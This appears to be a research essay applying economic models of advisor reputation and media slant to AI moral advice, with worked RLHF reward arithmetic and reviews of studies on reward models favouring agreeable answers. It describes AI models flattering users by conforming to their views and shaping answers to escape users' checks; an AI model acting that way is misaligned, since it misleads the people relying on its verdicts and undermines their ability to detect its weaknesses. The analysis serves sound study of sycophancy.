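The company still wants its model's answers to resemble those of a model as good as advertised, but to avoid scrutiny it now discounts each possible answer by how often users check it. With these precisions, the discount makes an answer that users check a quarter of the time only about 9% as attractive to the company as one they never check. The safest answers are then those close to the user's view.

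Users produce this conformity only if they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones. Cheng and Reshidi give a condition that guarantees some conformity. At these precisions, the condition is met if the chance of a check jumps by just over six percentage points as soon as an answer departs from the user's expectation. Even users who check 90% of unsurprising answers and all surprising ones would therefore induce some conformity. But this depends on very high advertised precision. If the company advertised a precision of only 0.6, being checked would hurt the advisor so little more than not being checked that no pattern of checking could meet the condition.

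Conformity also needn't appear near the user's prior view. If checking starts to rise only for quite surprising answers, the model's best policy is to exaggerate small departures from that view, understate moderate ones and exaggerate extreme ones. Conformity varies by topic too. It fades when the model is almost as good as advertised, because there is little shortfall to conceal. It also fades when the model knows almost nothing about the topic, because honest estimates would all be so close to the user's view that they would reveal how little the model knows.

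### Do people check surprising answers more?

In this setup, it is often irrational to check surprising answers. Bolder answers are more likely to come from the better model, so a user who only wants an accurate estimate has less to gain from checking them. Cheng and Reshidi show that it makes sense to check surprising answers more only if the stakes rise fast enough with surprise. For example, an employee has reason to check them more if their boss blames them for mistakes only when they depart from normal practice.

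The evidence on whether users check AI answers is mixed. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified its answers, and only 14 said they always did. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they skipped fact-checking unless an answer seemed obviously false. About 39% said that high stakes prompted them to double-check. In a qualitative study, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), one participant reported checking more when an answer seemed illogical, when a mistake would matter more, and when they knew too little to judge the answer.

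Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded which websites 199 people visited while answering six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Whether people checked an answer depended much less on the answer than on the person, including how much they already trusted chatbots. Some people checked everything and others checked nothing. For the company, this amounts to a constant rate of checking, which should produce exaggeration. But one question was which South American country ranks second for plant biodiversity, and few people have a firm enough opinion about that to be surprised by any answer. Yazan and colleagues also cite research in which people failed to fact-check search results that confirmed their beliefs. That research is probably the better guide to questions on which people hold strong views, as they often do about morality.

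### Are moral questions two-way or graded?

Moral judgments can be two-way verdicts or positions on a scale. The Reddit forum asks who was at fault, which usually invites a two-way verdict. Other questions call for a scale, such as how wrong an act was, how much someone owes a former partner, or how sure an advisor is that an act was wrong. A person who asks an AI model for a yes or no often gets a long answer full of qualifications, which is closer to a position on a scale.

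The scales used for moral judgments have a minimum and a maximum, unlike the one in Cheng and Reshidi's model. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, asked two small AI models to rate acts from 0 to 100. One, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gave killing an average of 99.5, with almost no variation, which leaves little room to exaggerate how wrong killing is. Breaking the law left far more room. The other model's average ratings of it differed by 36 points depending on the occupation the user implied.

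A rating can be far from public opinion without being an exaggeration. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of short moral scenarios with people's. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The models might have exaggerated in both directions, or their ratings might have matched what they learned in training. To tell which, we would need to know what ratings the models' evidence supported.

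### What could count as a check on a moral verdict?

A user can often check the facts behind a moral verdict, such as whether a friend was hurt or whether a charity's money reaches anyone. For the verdict itself, the nearest thing to a check is usually a second opinion from a friend, a book or another AI model. Cheng and Reshidi argue that an imperfect check would still give a weak model a reason to avoid scrutiny, which is right if the check's errors are random. But a friend who shares the user's moral views will tend to reject the same answers the user would. Agreeing with the user then helps the model pass the check, even if the user checks every answer equally often.

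People may also care less about checking this kind of advice. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when an AI model was unsure about health questions, compared with 58% for relationship and family advice.

### Does an AI developer commit to a policy?

Cheng and Reshidi argue that a company can't weigh each question as it arrives but can decide during training how its model turns what it has learned into what it says. This is partly convincing, because training does shape a model's general habits, which last until the next update. But the theory requires both that the company has a policy and that users understand it, and few users know what the model's habits are.

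If users mistakenly expect honesty, the company faces a temptation like the one Ottaviani and Sørensen described, and it has a reason to exaggerate even if it knows its model is weak. If users grow suspicious and the company can't commit to honesty, users may stop believing precise answers. They would then learn little more from "This was a 73 out of 100" than from "this was worse than you think".

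A more serious problem for moral questions is that the company has to know how precise its model actually is. It can measure this in mathematics, but not in ethics, where there is no answer key. If nobody knows an advisor's ability, the advisor can't make its answers bolder or more cautious to match it. The audience can then infer the advisor's evidence from its answer, so Ottaviani and Sørensen's result for experts who don't know their own ability applies, and that result favours conformity.

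### Which moral questions should draw which lean?

None of these papers tests its theory on moral verdicts, so the predictions here are inferences. These predictions also assume that training or competition rewards a developer for making its model look reliable.

An AI model is most likely to conform to the user's view on yes-or-no questions where the user is fairly sure of the answer and the truth will probably never come out. "Was I wrong to go out without making dinner?" is a typical case. Conformity is also likely on questions of degree, if following an unexpected answer would be a burden. Someone who asks how much of their income they owe their elderly parents will probably ask somebody else if the answer is three times what they had in mind. If the company advertises its model as nearly expert, the model's safest answer is a figure near the one the user expected.

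Exaggeration is more likely for graded questions that people ask out of curiosity and never follow up, such as how bad it is to eat meat on a scale from 0 to 100. It also requires the developer to suspect that its model is weaker at ethics than at the tasks it advertises. An exaggerating model would say that eating meat is much worse than the user thinks when its evidence suggests it is only somewhat worse, and would be too lenient when the evidence points the other way.

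Audiences already rate grave acts near the harsh end of the scale, so an advisor has little room to be harsher. An advisor who wanted to stand out would have to be more lenient, and on a question like murder, people would probably doubt its values before they were impressed by its evidence.

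## Do human advisors slant when they are judged this way?

In experiments, many people falsify a report to suit their audience when their pay depends on what that audience thinks of it, although a sizeable minority stay honest even when lying would earn them more. News coverage also leans toward its readers' politics, but it is harder to work out why. Researchers can supply the evidence in a laboratory, but they rarely know what a reporter's evidence showed, so they can't measure how far a news story departs from it.

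### Paying people to seem truthful

Thaler (2021), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, recruited 750 American social media users, half of them leaning Democratic and half Republican. Half became senders and half receivers. One question was whether undocumented immigrants in Texas committed violent felonies at a higher or lower rate than US citizens. Each question worked like this:

1. The receiver said how likely each answer was, in steps of ten percentage points.
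2. The sender learned the right answer and chose a true or a false message for each prior the receiver might hold. Sometimes the sender also knew the receiver's party.
3. The receiver, who earned more for accurate ratings, said how likely each message was to be true.

Some senders could earn more if the receiver rated their message as likely to be true, while the ratings did not affect other senders' pay. The stakes were small, since a good rating only improved a sender's chance of a $100 bonus instead of a $10 one, and only ten participants received any bonus.

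Senders who were not paid for their ratings sent false messages 21% of the time. Paying senders for their ratings raised that rate by 7.3 percentage points (standard error 2.5), or about a third. The share of senders who never sent a false message fell from 43% to 21%.

Senders who were paid for ratings fitted their lies to the audience. Among receivers with the same prior, they were 7.1 percentage points more likely to send a false message if it suited the receiver's party than if the truth did. Without pay for ratings, the difference was half a point. Paid senders were also about 25 points more likely to lie to a receiver who was certain of the wrong answer than to one who was certain of the right answer.

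Even a rational receiver can create this temptation. Suppose a receiver gives the right answer a 30% chance and thinks that senders tell the truth three times in four. By Bayes' rule, the receiver should rate a true message as 56% likely to be true and a false one as 88% likely. But if receivers trusted senders completely, they would rate every message as certainly true, and senders would lose nothing by being honest. Thaler shows that honesty is therefore always an equilibrium when receivers are rational. The senders evidently didn't expect receivers to trust them that much.

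Senders had some reason not to slant their messages by party, since they would probably have earned more by paying closer attention to receivers' stated beliefs and less to their politics. Receivers matched with paid senders rated messages that favoured their own party as 60% likely to be true, and messages that went against it as 49% likely. Part of that gap reflects what receivers already believed. Senders overestimated the effect of party, predicting a gap of 30 points for receivers with no prior leaning. Some of the slant therefore catered to a bias that receivers held only weakly.

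Receivers rated paid and unpaid senders as equally truthful, to within about a point, although Thaler told them how their sender was paid and had let them try the sender's role in a practice round. Unlike the readers in the newspaper model, these receivers didn't discount the messages, so false ones could mislead them more than the equilibrium theory allows.

The experiment is closer to Prendergast's model of an employee than to Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of a newspaper. Every sender knew the right answer, so none had poor evidence to hide, and each earned money based on one person's opinion of one message. Thaler also paid another group for seeming more truthful than a rival over the whole session, which is more like having a general reputation. This had no significant effect on how often they lied, and the receiver's party mattered less to them. The estimates are imprecise, but they are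 a reason not to assume that concern for a reputation built over many reports distorts what people say as much as a reward for each report does.

### Do senders expect bias or just disagreement?

A receiver may distrust an unwelcome message because it conflicts with a prior belief or because the receiver would prefer it to be false. Thaler ran a second experiment, with 500 senders and 50 receivers, to isolate the effect of preference. Receivers first guessed a number that they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. A computer then showed them two messages, one true and one false, about whether the answer was higher or lower than their guess.

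A receiver who follows Bayes' rule has no reason to believe one message over the other. Yet receivers thought the message that suited their party was the true one 38% of the time, chose the other 29% of the time, and otherwise called it a tie. Because there was no human sender to suspect and no prior leaning either way, this is fairly direct evidence of a modest preference for agreeable news.

Senders saw the right answer and bet on which message a receiver would believe. Those with money at stake chose the false message 14.5 percentage points more often when it favored the receiver's party than when the true message did. Later, between 56% and 63% of senders on each political question accepted a slightly lower payoff to make sure they could take the receiver's party into account when choosing a message, compared with fewer than half on neutral questions.

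The receivers never saw these bets, so the senders deceived nobody. The bets are better evidence of what senders believed about their audience than of their willingness to lie. But they reproduce the pattern of the main experiment with different people, and they make that pattern hard to explain unless senders expected political bias. In the main experiment, then, senders' response to receivers' priors fits the inference account, and their extra response to receivers' party fits the taste account.

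### When the truth always comes out

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, removed taste altogether by asking about coloured balls. Nobody wants a ball to be blue. Their 94 participants at Bocconi University in Milan played 64 rounds, as either reporters or evaluators:

1. A computer drew a ball from one of two urns, with equal probability. Each ball had a coloured shell and a hidden core. In the informative urn, shell and core always matched. In the other, the shell gave no clue to the core.
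2. The reporter saw only the shell, without knowing which urn it came from, and reported a colour. Reporters had to report a blue shell as blue but could report an orange one as either colour.
3. The evaluator saw the report and the core, then estimated the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earned that percentage of one euro.

The informative urn stands for an expert with good evidence, and the core for the truth, which came out every time. Everyone knew that blue cores were more common. In some rounds they made up 60% of the total and in others 80%. This table shows what a reporter with an orange shell could expect from an evaluator who trusted the report, and how often reporters planned to be honest:

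| | 60% of cores blue | 80% of cores blue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the core is orange too | 67% | 43% |
| Expected rating for reporting orange | 44% | 29% |
| Expected rating for reporting blue | 22% | 38% |
| Reporters who planned to be honest | 49% | 37% |
| The same, facing a computer that always trusted them | 66% | 34% |

When 80% of cores are blue, a core inside an orange shell is still probably blue. An honest report of orange will therefore probably turn out wrong, so honesty can't be an equilibrium even though every report gets checked. Gentzkow and Shapiro exclude this case by assumption in their newspaper model. When 60% of cores are blue, honesty can be an equilibrium, provided evaluators expect it.

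Reporters were more honest when the prior was weaker, as the theory predicts, and the difference was statistically significant. The theory was less accurate about how often they would be honest. It predicts no honesty with the strong prior, but reporters planned to be honest 37% of the time, even though lying would have raised their expected rating by about ten points. With the weak prior, honesty led to a slightly higher expected rating given how the evaluators actually behaved, but reporters chose it only half the time.

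Reporters varied widely around these averages. About 41% mostly lied under both priors, and 30% were mostly honest under both. Only 15% were mostly honest under the weak prior and mostly lied under the strong one.

The evaluators also departed from the theory. Reporters lied more under the strong prior, so evaluators should have inferred less about a reporter's evidence from a blue report that proved wrong. Instead, they punished such reports more, giving them an average rating of 30% when reporters' actual behaviour justified 44%. This mistake did some good because it reduced the reward for lying.

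To see how much honesty depended on being believed, Meloso and colleagues had another 47 people report to a computer programmed to treat their reports as honest. Honesty rose to 66% with the weak prior and stayed about the same with the strong one. So some of the reporters who lied to human evaluators probably did so because they doubted the evaluators would believe them. The experiment involves small sums and an artificial task, but it shows that concern for reputation can make people conform even when their audience has no preference about the answer.

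### Recommending what the listener already prefers

In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh tested the shop assistant's temptation to recommend whatever the customer will accept. In 2011, they had 80 Indiana University students play consultants and clients. The consultant knew which of two projects was good. The client could choose either project or a fallback whose value the consultant didn't know. The consultant earned $8 if the client chose either project and nothing otherwise.

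Consultants recommended the wrong project about 10% of the time when the good project was worth $10 to the client, whether it was project A or project B. In another version, A was worth $10 if it was the good one, but B was worth only $5. Consultants recommended A in 62% of the cases where B was better, and B in 3% of the cases where A was better. The model predicts that they would always recommend A if nobody minded lying.

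Clients partly corrected for this, accepting 58% of recommendations for A, compared with 81% when the projects were equally valuable. Given how often consultants lied, clients would have earned the most by accepting about 61%. They were much better than Thaler's receivers at allowing for the advisor's motives, perhaps because they saw the outcome of their choice each round.

The students also played a version of Morris's problem, in which an advisor fears seeming prejudiced. Half the consultants now earned more for selling A than B, while the others stayed neutral, earning $8 for either. Clients couldn't tell which kind they had. The neutral consultants recommended B in 51% of the cases where A was better, compared with about 10% when clients knew they were neutral. Clients didn't seem to expect this, since they accepted 72% of recommendations for B when accepting about 66% would have been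 best.

All 80 students played the versions in the same order, ending with the one in which project A was more valuable, so some may have grown used to lying by then. Because players in a session influence each other, Chung and Harbaugh treated each of the four sessions as one observation. The lean toward the client's preferred project was large in all four.

Some people in each of these experiments rarely lied. A fifth of Thaler's paid senders never sent a false message, 30% of the Bocconi reporters were mostly honest whatever the prior, and eight of the 40 consultants lied less than 20% of the time when lying paid. Their honesty makes advice more informative than it would be in models where nobody dislikes lying. It also makes lying more profitable for everyone else, because listeners keep believing what they hear. Consultants who lied 10% more often earned about 40 cents more over the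 session. In a profession that promotes its most successful advisors, honest ones might gradually become rarer, though none of these experiments lasted long enough to show this.

### News that readers can check quickly

If advisors slant their reports to look accurate, they should stop when the audience is about to learn the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro looked for this in forecasts. When weather forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. This fits the theory, but people also plan their days around the weather, so they may want accuracy more than agreement.

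Sport is a better test, because fans have strong feelings and most of them lose little by believing a bad prediction. If readers simply enjoy agreeable news, a New York newspaper should predict too many wins for New York teams. Gentzkow and Shapiro compared the New York Times sports editor's football picks from 1994 to 2000 with the betting odds. Relative to the odds, the editor picked the Giants more often than the average team and the Jets less often, and showed no overall favouritism toward the home teams. In similar data from the Boston Globe, six experts favoured the local Patriots more than the average team, but treated many other teams much the same way.

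These results count against a simple taste theory, since slant that came from taste should persist even when claims can be checked quickly, while advisors who want to look accurate should slant little in that case. But the evidence covers only a handful of forecasters and three local teams. It also includes no stories by the same writers that nobody could check, so it can't show that checking kept them honest.

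Financial forecasts offer more variation, but the explanation is less clear. Analysts' earnings forecasts are more optimistic for companies with volatile earnings, where errors are harder to detect, and some studies find that the bias shrinks as the earnings announcement approaches. Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest analysts worry more about their reputations when a mistake will be obvious. Terence Lim, who documented the pattern across companies, thought analysts were flattering companies to get private information. Analysts also tend to know more as the announcement approaches, which would improve their forecasts even if nobody checked them.

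### Television stations with more rivals

Competition offers another way to tell reputation from taste, because only the reputation model expects rivals to reduce slant.

Gentzkow and Shapiro measured how much speaking time local television news gave George W. Bush and Al Gore in the 30 days before the 2000 presidential election, using data on 74 stations in 58 American markets. Each station's score was the squared difference between Bush's share of that time and one half, so equal time scored 0 and time for only one candidate scored 0.25.

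Each additional station broadcasting local news in a market was associated with a drop of 0.0057 in the average score (standard error 0.0025), about a third of a standard deviation. That is roughly the difference between a 58–42 split and equal time. The relationship held after controlling for region, population, income and the total time stations gave the candidates.

The direction of the result favours the reputation model, but the measure doesn't fit either theory well. Equal time isn't the same as accuracy, and the score doesn't record whether a station favoured the candidate its own viewers preferred. Markets with more stations may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as how evenly their voters were divided. This is suggestive evidence that competition made coverage more balanced, and weaker evidence that fear of exposure was the reason.

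### Whose politics a newspaper follows

In the largest of these studies, *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) examined whether newspapers' slant follows the views of their readers or their owners. They measured the slant of 429 American dailies by comparing their language with that of members of Congress. In 2005, for example, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A newspaper counted as leaning right if its news stories used more of the Republicans' phrases.

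Differences in the politics of newspapers' potential readers explained about 20% of the variation in slant. Differences in ownership explained about 4%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Newspapers with the same owner still differed in slant depending on where they were sold. The average newspaper's slant was close to the level that would have maximised its profits.

To test whether newspapers had instead shaped their readers' politics, Gentzkow and Shapiro used only the differences in local politics associated with church attendance, which a newspaper's choice of phrases is unlikely to affect. The relationship between local politics and slant remained. This is fairly convincing evidence that newspapers respond to their readers, even though most of the variation in slant has other sources, presumably including measurement error.

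The study found that, within the same metropolitan area, right-leaning newspapers sold relatively better in ZIP codes where a larger share of political donations went to Republicans. It can't establish why readers prefer like-minded newspapers, because the same pattern would appear whether they enjoyed agreeable news or sincerely thought those newspapers were more accurate. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite both theories as grounds for their model of demand. Their index also compares newspapers only with each other, so it can't show which of them departed from the evidence.

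A much older case involves a moral verdict on lynching. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite Jessie Daniel Ames, who wrote in 1938 that newspaper editors in the American South were unanimously against mob violence as individuals, but in print reflected the views of "the people upon whose goodwill their papers depend for revenue". Southern editorials of the period almost universally condoned lynchings. If Ames was right about the editors' private views, they were publishing the opposite of their own moral judgment. Readers may have thought that an editor who condemned lynching had poor judgment, or they may just have refused to buy a paper that condemned it. Either would have given editors the same reason to keep their own views out of the paper.

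## What do the models predict for an AI moral judge trained on approval?

The Southern editors knew they would suffer for publishing an unpopular editorial. Approval training can give a language model the same tendency to tell people what they already believe, without the model being aware of any penalty for disagreeing.

### Matching the parts

| Part of the economic models | Counterpart in approval training |
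|---|---|
| Advisor | The language model in training |
| Audience | Raters, users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or an AI model that grades answers in their place |
| Prior | What the person scoring the answer already believes, and whatever the prompt reveals about the user's own view |
| Signal | What the model has learned, plus the details of the case |
| Reporting strategy | The model's probability of giving each possible answer |
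| Reputation | The score the reward model gives an answer |
| Check | Anything that shows the scorer whether the answer was right, such as running a piece of code |

Reputation is the part of these models that fits approval training least well. A newspaper carries its reputation from one story to the next, while a reward model scores each answer separately. In this respect, approval training is closer to Prendergast's model of a manager, or to Thaler's payments for each message, than to the newspaper model.

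The company behind an AI model has a lasting reputation, and Cheng and Reshidi argue that the company's wish to look reliable could cause sycophancy even if training never rewarded agreement. However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found little evidence that market forces or users' choices push AI models toward more distorting sycophancy. The predictions below depend only on how training scores the answers.

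### How selection can replace a motive

Suppose a model in training receives the teenager's question about the missing dinner, and the teenager was in fact out of line. The model produces several answers, some of which take the teenager's side. If those score higher, training makes similar answers more likely. The model can therefore learn to side with the person asking without knowing that raters exist. It might also learn to work out what raters want, which would make it more like the economists' strategic advisor.

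Economic models of advisors can help predict how an AI moral judge will answer, because they show which reports bring an advisor the most reward, and training moves an AI toward the answers that raters reward most. The comparison holds only to the extent that raters reward answers the way economists assume audiences reward advisors.

### When training makes a model more agreeable

Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when this selection increases agreement. They describe training as a compromise between getting a high reward and staying close to the starting model. The best compromise multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here r is the answer's reward, and β (beta) is how strongly training favors reward in this compromise.

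Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

change in the chance of agreeing = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, and Cov is the covariance over the same answers. Training increases agreement exactly when the covariance is positive, which happens when agreeing answers are more common among highly rewarded answers than among all answers.

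Suppose the starting model sides with the teenager 40% of the time, and every answer that does so scores one point more than every answer that doesn't. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of siding with the teenager by e (about 2.72). The odds rise from 0.67 to 1.81, so the trained model sides with the teenager 64% of the time. The share is 83% with β = 2 and 93% with β = 3.

Stronger training on approval doesn't always produce more sycophancy, because rewards usually vary among agreeing answers and among disagreeing ones. Under weak training, agreement rises if agreeing answers have the higher average reward and falls if disagreeing answers do. Under strong training, a few answers with exceptionally high rewards can determine the result. Suppose 40% of answers agree at first and each of them scores 1, while nine in ten disagreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreeing answers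 have the higher average, so weak training (β = 0.1) raises agreement to 41%. Strong training (β = 1) lowers it to 10%, because the disagreeing answers that score 5 become much more common.

The result applies to moral verdicts as well as facts, because A measures only whether an answer agrees with the user, not whether it is true. But the result assumes that training reaches the ideal compromise, which real training only approximates.

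### Where the reward for agreement comes from

The reward model learns from raters' choices, so Shapira and colleagues looked for a property of those choices that predicts whether the reward will favor agreement. Only *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other doesn't, directly compare the two kinds of answer. The *mixed-pair bias statistic* is the log odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, averaged over all mixed pairs. If raters' choices fit the preference formula given in the first section, the statistic equals the difference in average reward between the two kinds of answer. If they fit it only roughly, the statistic must exceed an allowance for the error to guarantee that agreeing answers get a higher average reward.

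Gentle training can reduce agreement even when the agreeing answer wins most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs. In the tenth, the agreeing answer is so bad that they choose it only 1% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so gentle training would reduce agreement.

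Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which users hinted at a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

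On the other 60–70% of prompts, the correction earned the higher reward, so training should have made a model less sycophantic there. Shapira and colleagues tested this with a simple substitute for training: they drew several answers from another model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, agreement rose on the prompts where it earned the higher reward and fell on the others.

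These experiments included no moral verdicts. The researchers also used different instructions to produce the two kinds of answer, so the reward models may have favoured an encouraging tone as well as agreement. The three reward models were also small. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models that had favoured the right answer switched to a wrong one when the user suggested it. A DeBERTa model, from the same family as one of those three, switched 55% to 87% of the time, depending on the set of questions. Two larger Skywork models switched less often, but still did so 12% to 51% of the time.

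The raters' own choices favor agreement less strongly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how agreeable the answers were in three public sets of human ratings, as reported in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 36% of comparisons and less agreeable in 25%. In Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries, the figures were 16% and 14%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

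### The lean should be largest where nobody can check

This prediction combines the economists' results on checking with the training formula, and Shapira and colleagues didn't test it. Suppose the user is wrong, and raters who can't check choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time, which gives it the one-point advantage used above. Raters who know the right answer choose the agreeing one only 5% of the time. Starting from a model that agrees 40% of the time, with β = 1, the results are:

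| Raters who know the right answer | Raters who choose the agreeing answer | Trained model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 64% |
| 20% | 59% | 49% |
| 34% | 50% | 40% |
| 50% | 39% | 30% |

With these numbers, training stops increasing the agreement once about a third of raters know the answer. On a disputed moral question, there may be no raters who know it, or no way to identify them.

### The lean should grow with the strength of the audience's view

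In the newspaper model, confident readers induce more slant. The same should happen in training if raters choose the answer they think is right more often the surer they are. Suppose, for simplicity, that a rater who is 80% sure of an answer picks it 80% of the time. The same starting model would then end up here:

| Raters' confidence in the agreeing answer | Trained model agrees (β = 1) | Trained model agrees (β = 2) |
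|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 73% | 91% |
| 95% | 93% | 99.6% |

When β = 1, training multiplies the model's odds by the raters' odds. This is the Bayesian update for someone who treats the raters' opinion as independent evidence. When β = 2, training counts that opinion twice. Even β = 1 may be too high, because the model has already absorbed a good deal of public opinion from its pretraining text.

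This arithmetic is an inference, and real raters won't choose so neatly. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a related pattern, in which the preference for agreeable answers was stronger when the user seemed closed to disagreement.

### The lean should shrink where the model is already confident

Shapira and colleagues proved that, for a given difference in rewards, the change in agreement depends on p(1 − p), where p is the starting model's chance of agreeing. If p is close to 0% or 100%, training has little variation to select from. A reward that raises agreement from 40% to 64% would raise it only from 2% to 5%, or from 98% to 99%. Training on approval should therefore increase an AI moral judge's agreement with users more on who was at fault in a family quarrel than on whether robbing a stranger is wrong.

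Confidence doesn't fully protect a model from learning to agree. If raters were 95% sure and β were 2, a model that started out agreeing 2% of the time would end up agreeing 88% of the time. A model can also look confident without having judged anything. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which measures moral sycophancy at different stages of training, reports that models trained only on next-word prediction gave almost the same verdict regardless of the story.

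Cheng and Reshidi cite evidence that models give in to a mistaken user more often on international law than on elementary mathematics, and that they are more sycophantic on matters of opinion. They note that the usual training-based explanations weren't designed to account for such differences between topics. But training could well produce them, since raters can check elementary mathematics and models are already confident about it. To separate the effect of raters' checking from that of models' confidence, we would need questions that are easy to check but on which models are unsure, or questions that are hard to check but on which models are confident.

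### The lean should follow the audience, in two ways

Raters can reward an answer for siding with whoever is asking or for matching their own opinion. These habits lead to different predictions.

A model develops a user-matching lean if raters prefer the answer that takes the user's side, whichever side that is. As Shapira and colleagues note, the mixed-pair statistic can be positive for prompts on opposite sides of the same question. The model then learns that agreement scores well, and its verdict changes with the user's view if the prompt reveals it.

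A rater-pool lean develops if raters share an opinion and reward answers that match it, whoever is asking. For example, raters who believe a parent owes a teenager a cooked dinner would reward answers that blame the mother.

The next table shows how each habit would affect the quarrel. It assumes that clearing one person means blaming the other, that the starting model clears the person who asks in 40% of cases, that each habit is worth one point of reward, and that β = 1.

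| What raters reward | Teenager hears "not at fault" | Mother hears "not at fault" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 40% |
| Siding with whoever asks | 64% | 64% |
| Blaming the mother | 64% | 20% |
| Both | 83% | 40% |

In the last row, the two leans cancel out in the answers to the mother, so someone who looked only at those answers would conclude that training had changed nothing.

Hiring more raters with the same opinion won't remove this bias, just as averaging the airline managers' opinions didn't remove their shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* about raters whose judgment shifts under stressful working conditions. They offer it as a hypothesis to test, but the statistical point applies to any bias that raters share, including a moral one.

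There is some evidence that reward models have fixed opinions of this kind. The seven reward models that Elle tested tended to match the views of the same social groups (their rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67), and they kept their social biases when prompted to favour a particular group's views.

### People who rate answers to their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user because the rater finds it more supportive or shares the user's mistake. A shared mistake is most likely when the rater and the user are the same person. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on people's ratings of answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from separate raters. ChatGPT users rate answers to their own prompts when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

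The data from Bhattacharjee and colleagues partly fit the conjecture. On moral and interpersonal claims that their grader judged invalid, raters preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one by a margin of 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. The margin was 3 points in HH-RLHF, whose paid raters played the part of the user, and −2 points in Community Alignment. But across all types of claim, the margin was slightly larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena. The datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and raters, so comparing them isn't a clean test of the conjecture.

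Using separate raters might only replace a lean toward the user's moral views with a lean toward the raters' views. Someone who scores an answer to a stranger's question can still favour their own moral opinion. These biases would largely cancel out if the raters' opinions were evenly mixed, but would add up to a lean toward the majority view if most raters agreed.

### What no longer holds the lean back

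In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, readers discount the headlines they expect, so at some point a newspaper gains nothing by slanting further. Approval training has neither this discounting nor the limit it puts on slant.

First, raters may not discount agreement. Thaler's receivers trusted paid and unpaid senders almost equally, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' quarrel experiments described the flattering chatbot as objective. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes other research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

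Second, a reward model's scores stay fixed after fitting, even when the language model's behavior changes. If the language model begins to tell every teenager that they are in the right, that answer keeps its high score, so there is no equilibrium in which extra agreement stops raising the score. Developers can collect new ratings, but a rater who sees only the teenager's conversation can't know that the language model also told the mother she was in the right.

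Other things have to limit the lean toward what the audience already believes, such as the penalty for moving away from the starting model, rewards for other qualities, or public complaints. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but probably only because the flattery was so obvious. A slight lean in moral verdicts would be much harder to notice.

A judge who does react can remove the incentive altogether. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a person choosing between answers from two chatbots, one informed of the truth and one with no information. The person has enough background knowledge to rule out some answers but not to identify the right one. The uninformed chatbot has an incentive to give moderate answers, which the person is less likely to be able to rule out. If the person tosses a coin whenever both answers are plausible,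 moderate answers have the advantage. But if the person instead favors the more extreme answer to the right degree, that advantage disappears, and the informed chatbot does best by telling the truth.

This shows that human comparison can avoid rewarding sycophancy, but only if the chatbots and the judge adjust to each other and raters break ties toward the answer they least expected. The preference data suggest that raters lean slightly toward the answer they expected. Moral questions add another difficulty, because a rater's background knowledge may be just the opinion that causes this lean.

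### Lean without any taste for agreement

A model can also become sycophantic when its raters don't favour agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that seemingly neutral comparisons between answers can pass on sycophancy from the models that wrote the answers. The study covered only fairly small models and factual multiple-choice questions. Still, its result means that sycophancy in a finished model doesn't prove that the raters favoured agreement.

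AI graders can introduce their own bias toward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately chose values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI grader favour agreement. They then trained a small Llama model with grading instructions that either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The effect is modest, but it did not depend on human raters enjoying being agreed with.

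### What "more accurate" means in ethics

Gentzkow and Shapiro define a perfect newspaper as one that is always right. Raters of moral advice may not share a standard like this. One may think a good moral judge is consistent, another that they are compassionate, and a third that they say what a wise friend would say. If raters aren't trying to judge accuracy, the reputation model doesn't explain why they reward agreement.

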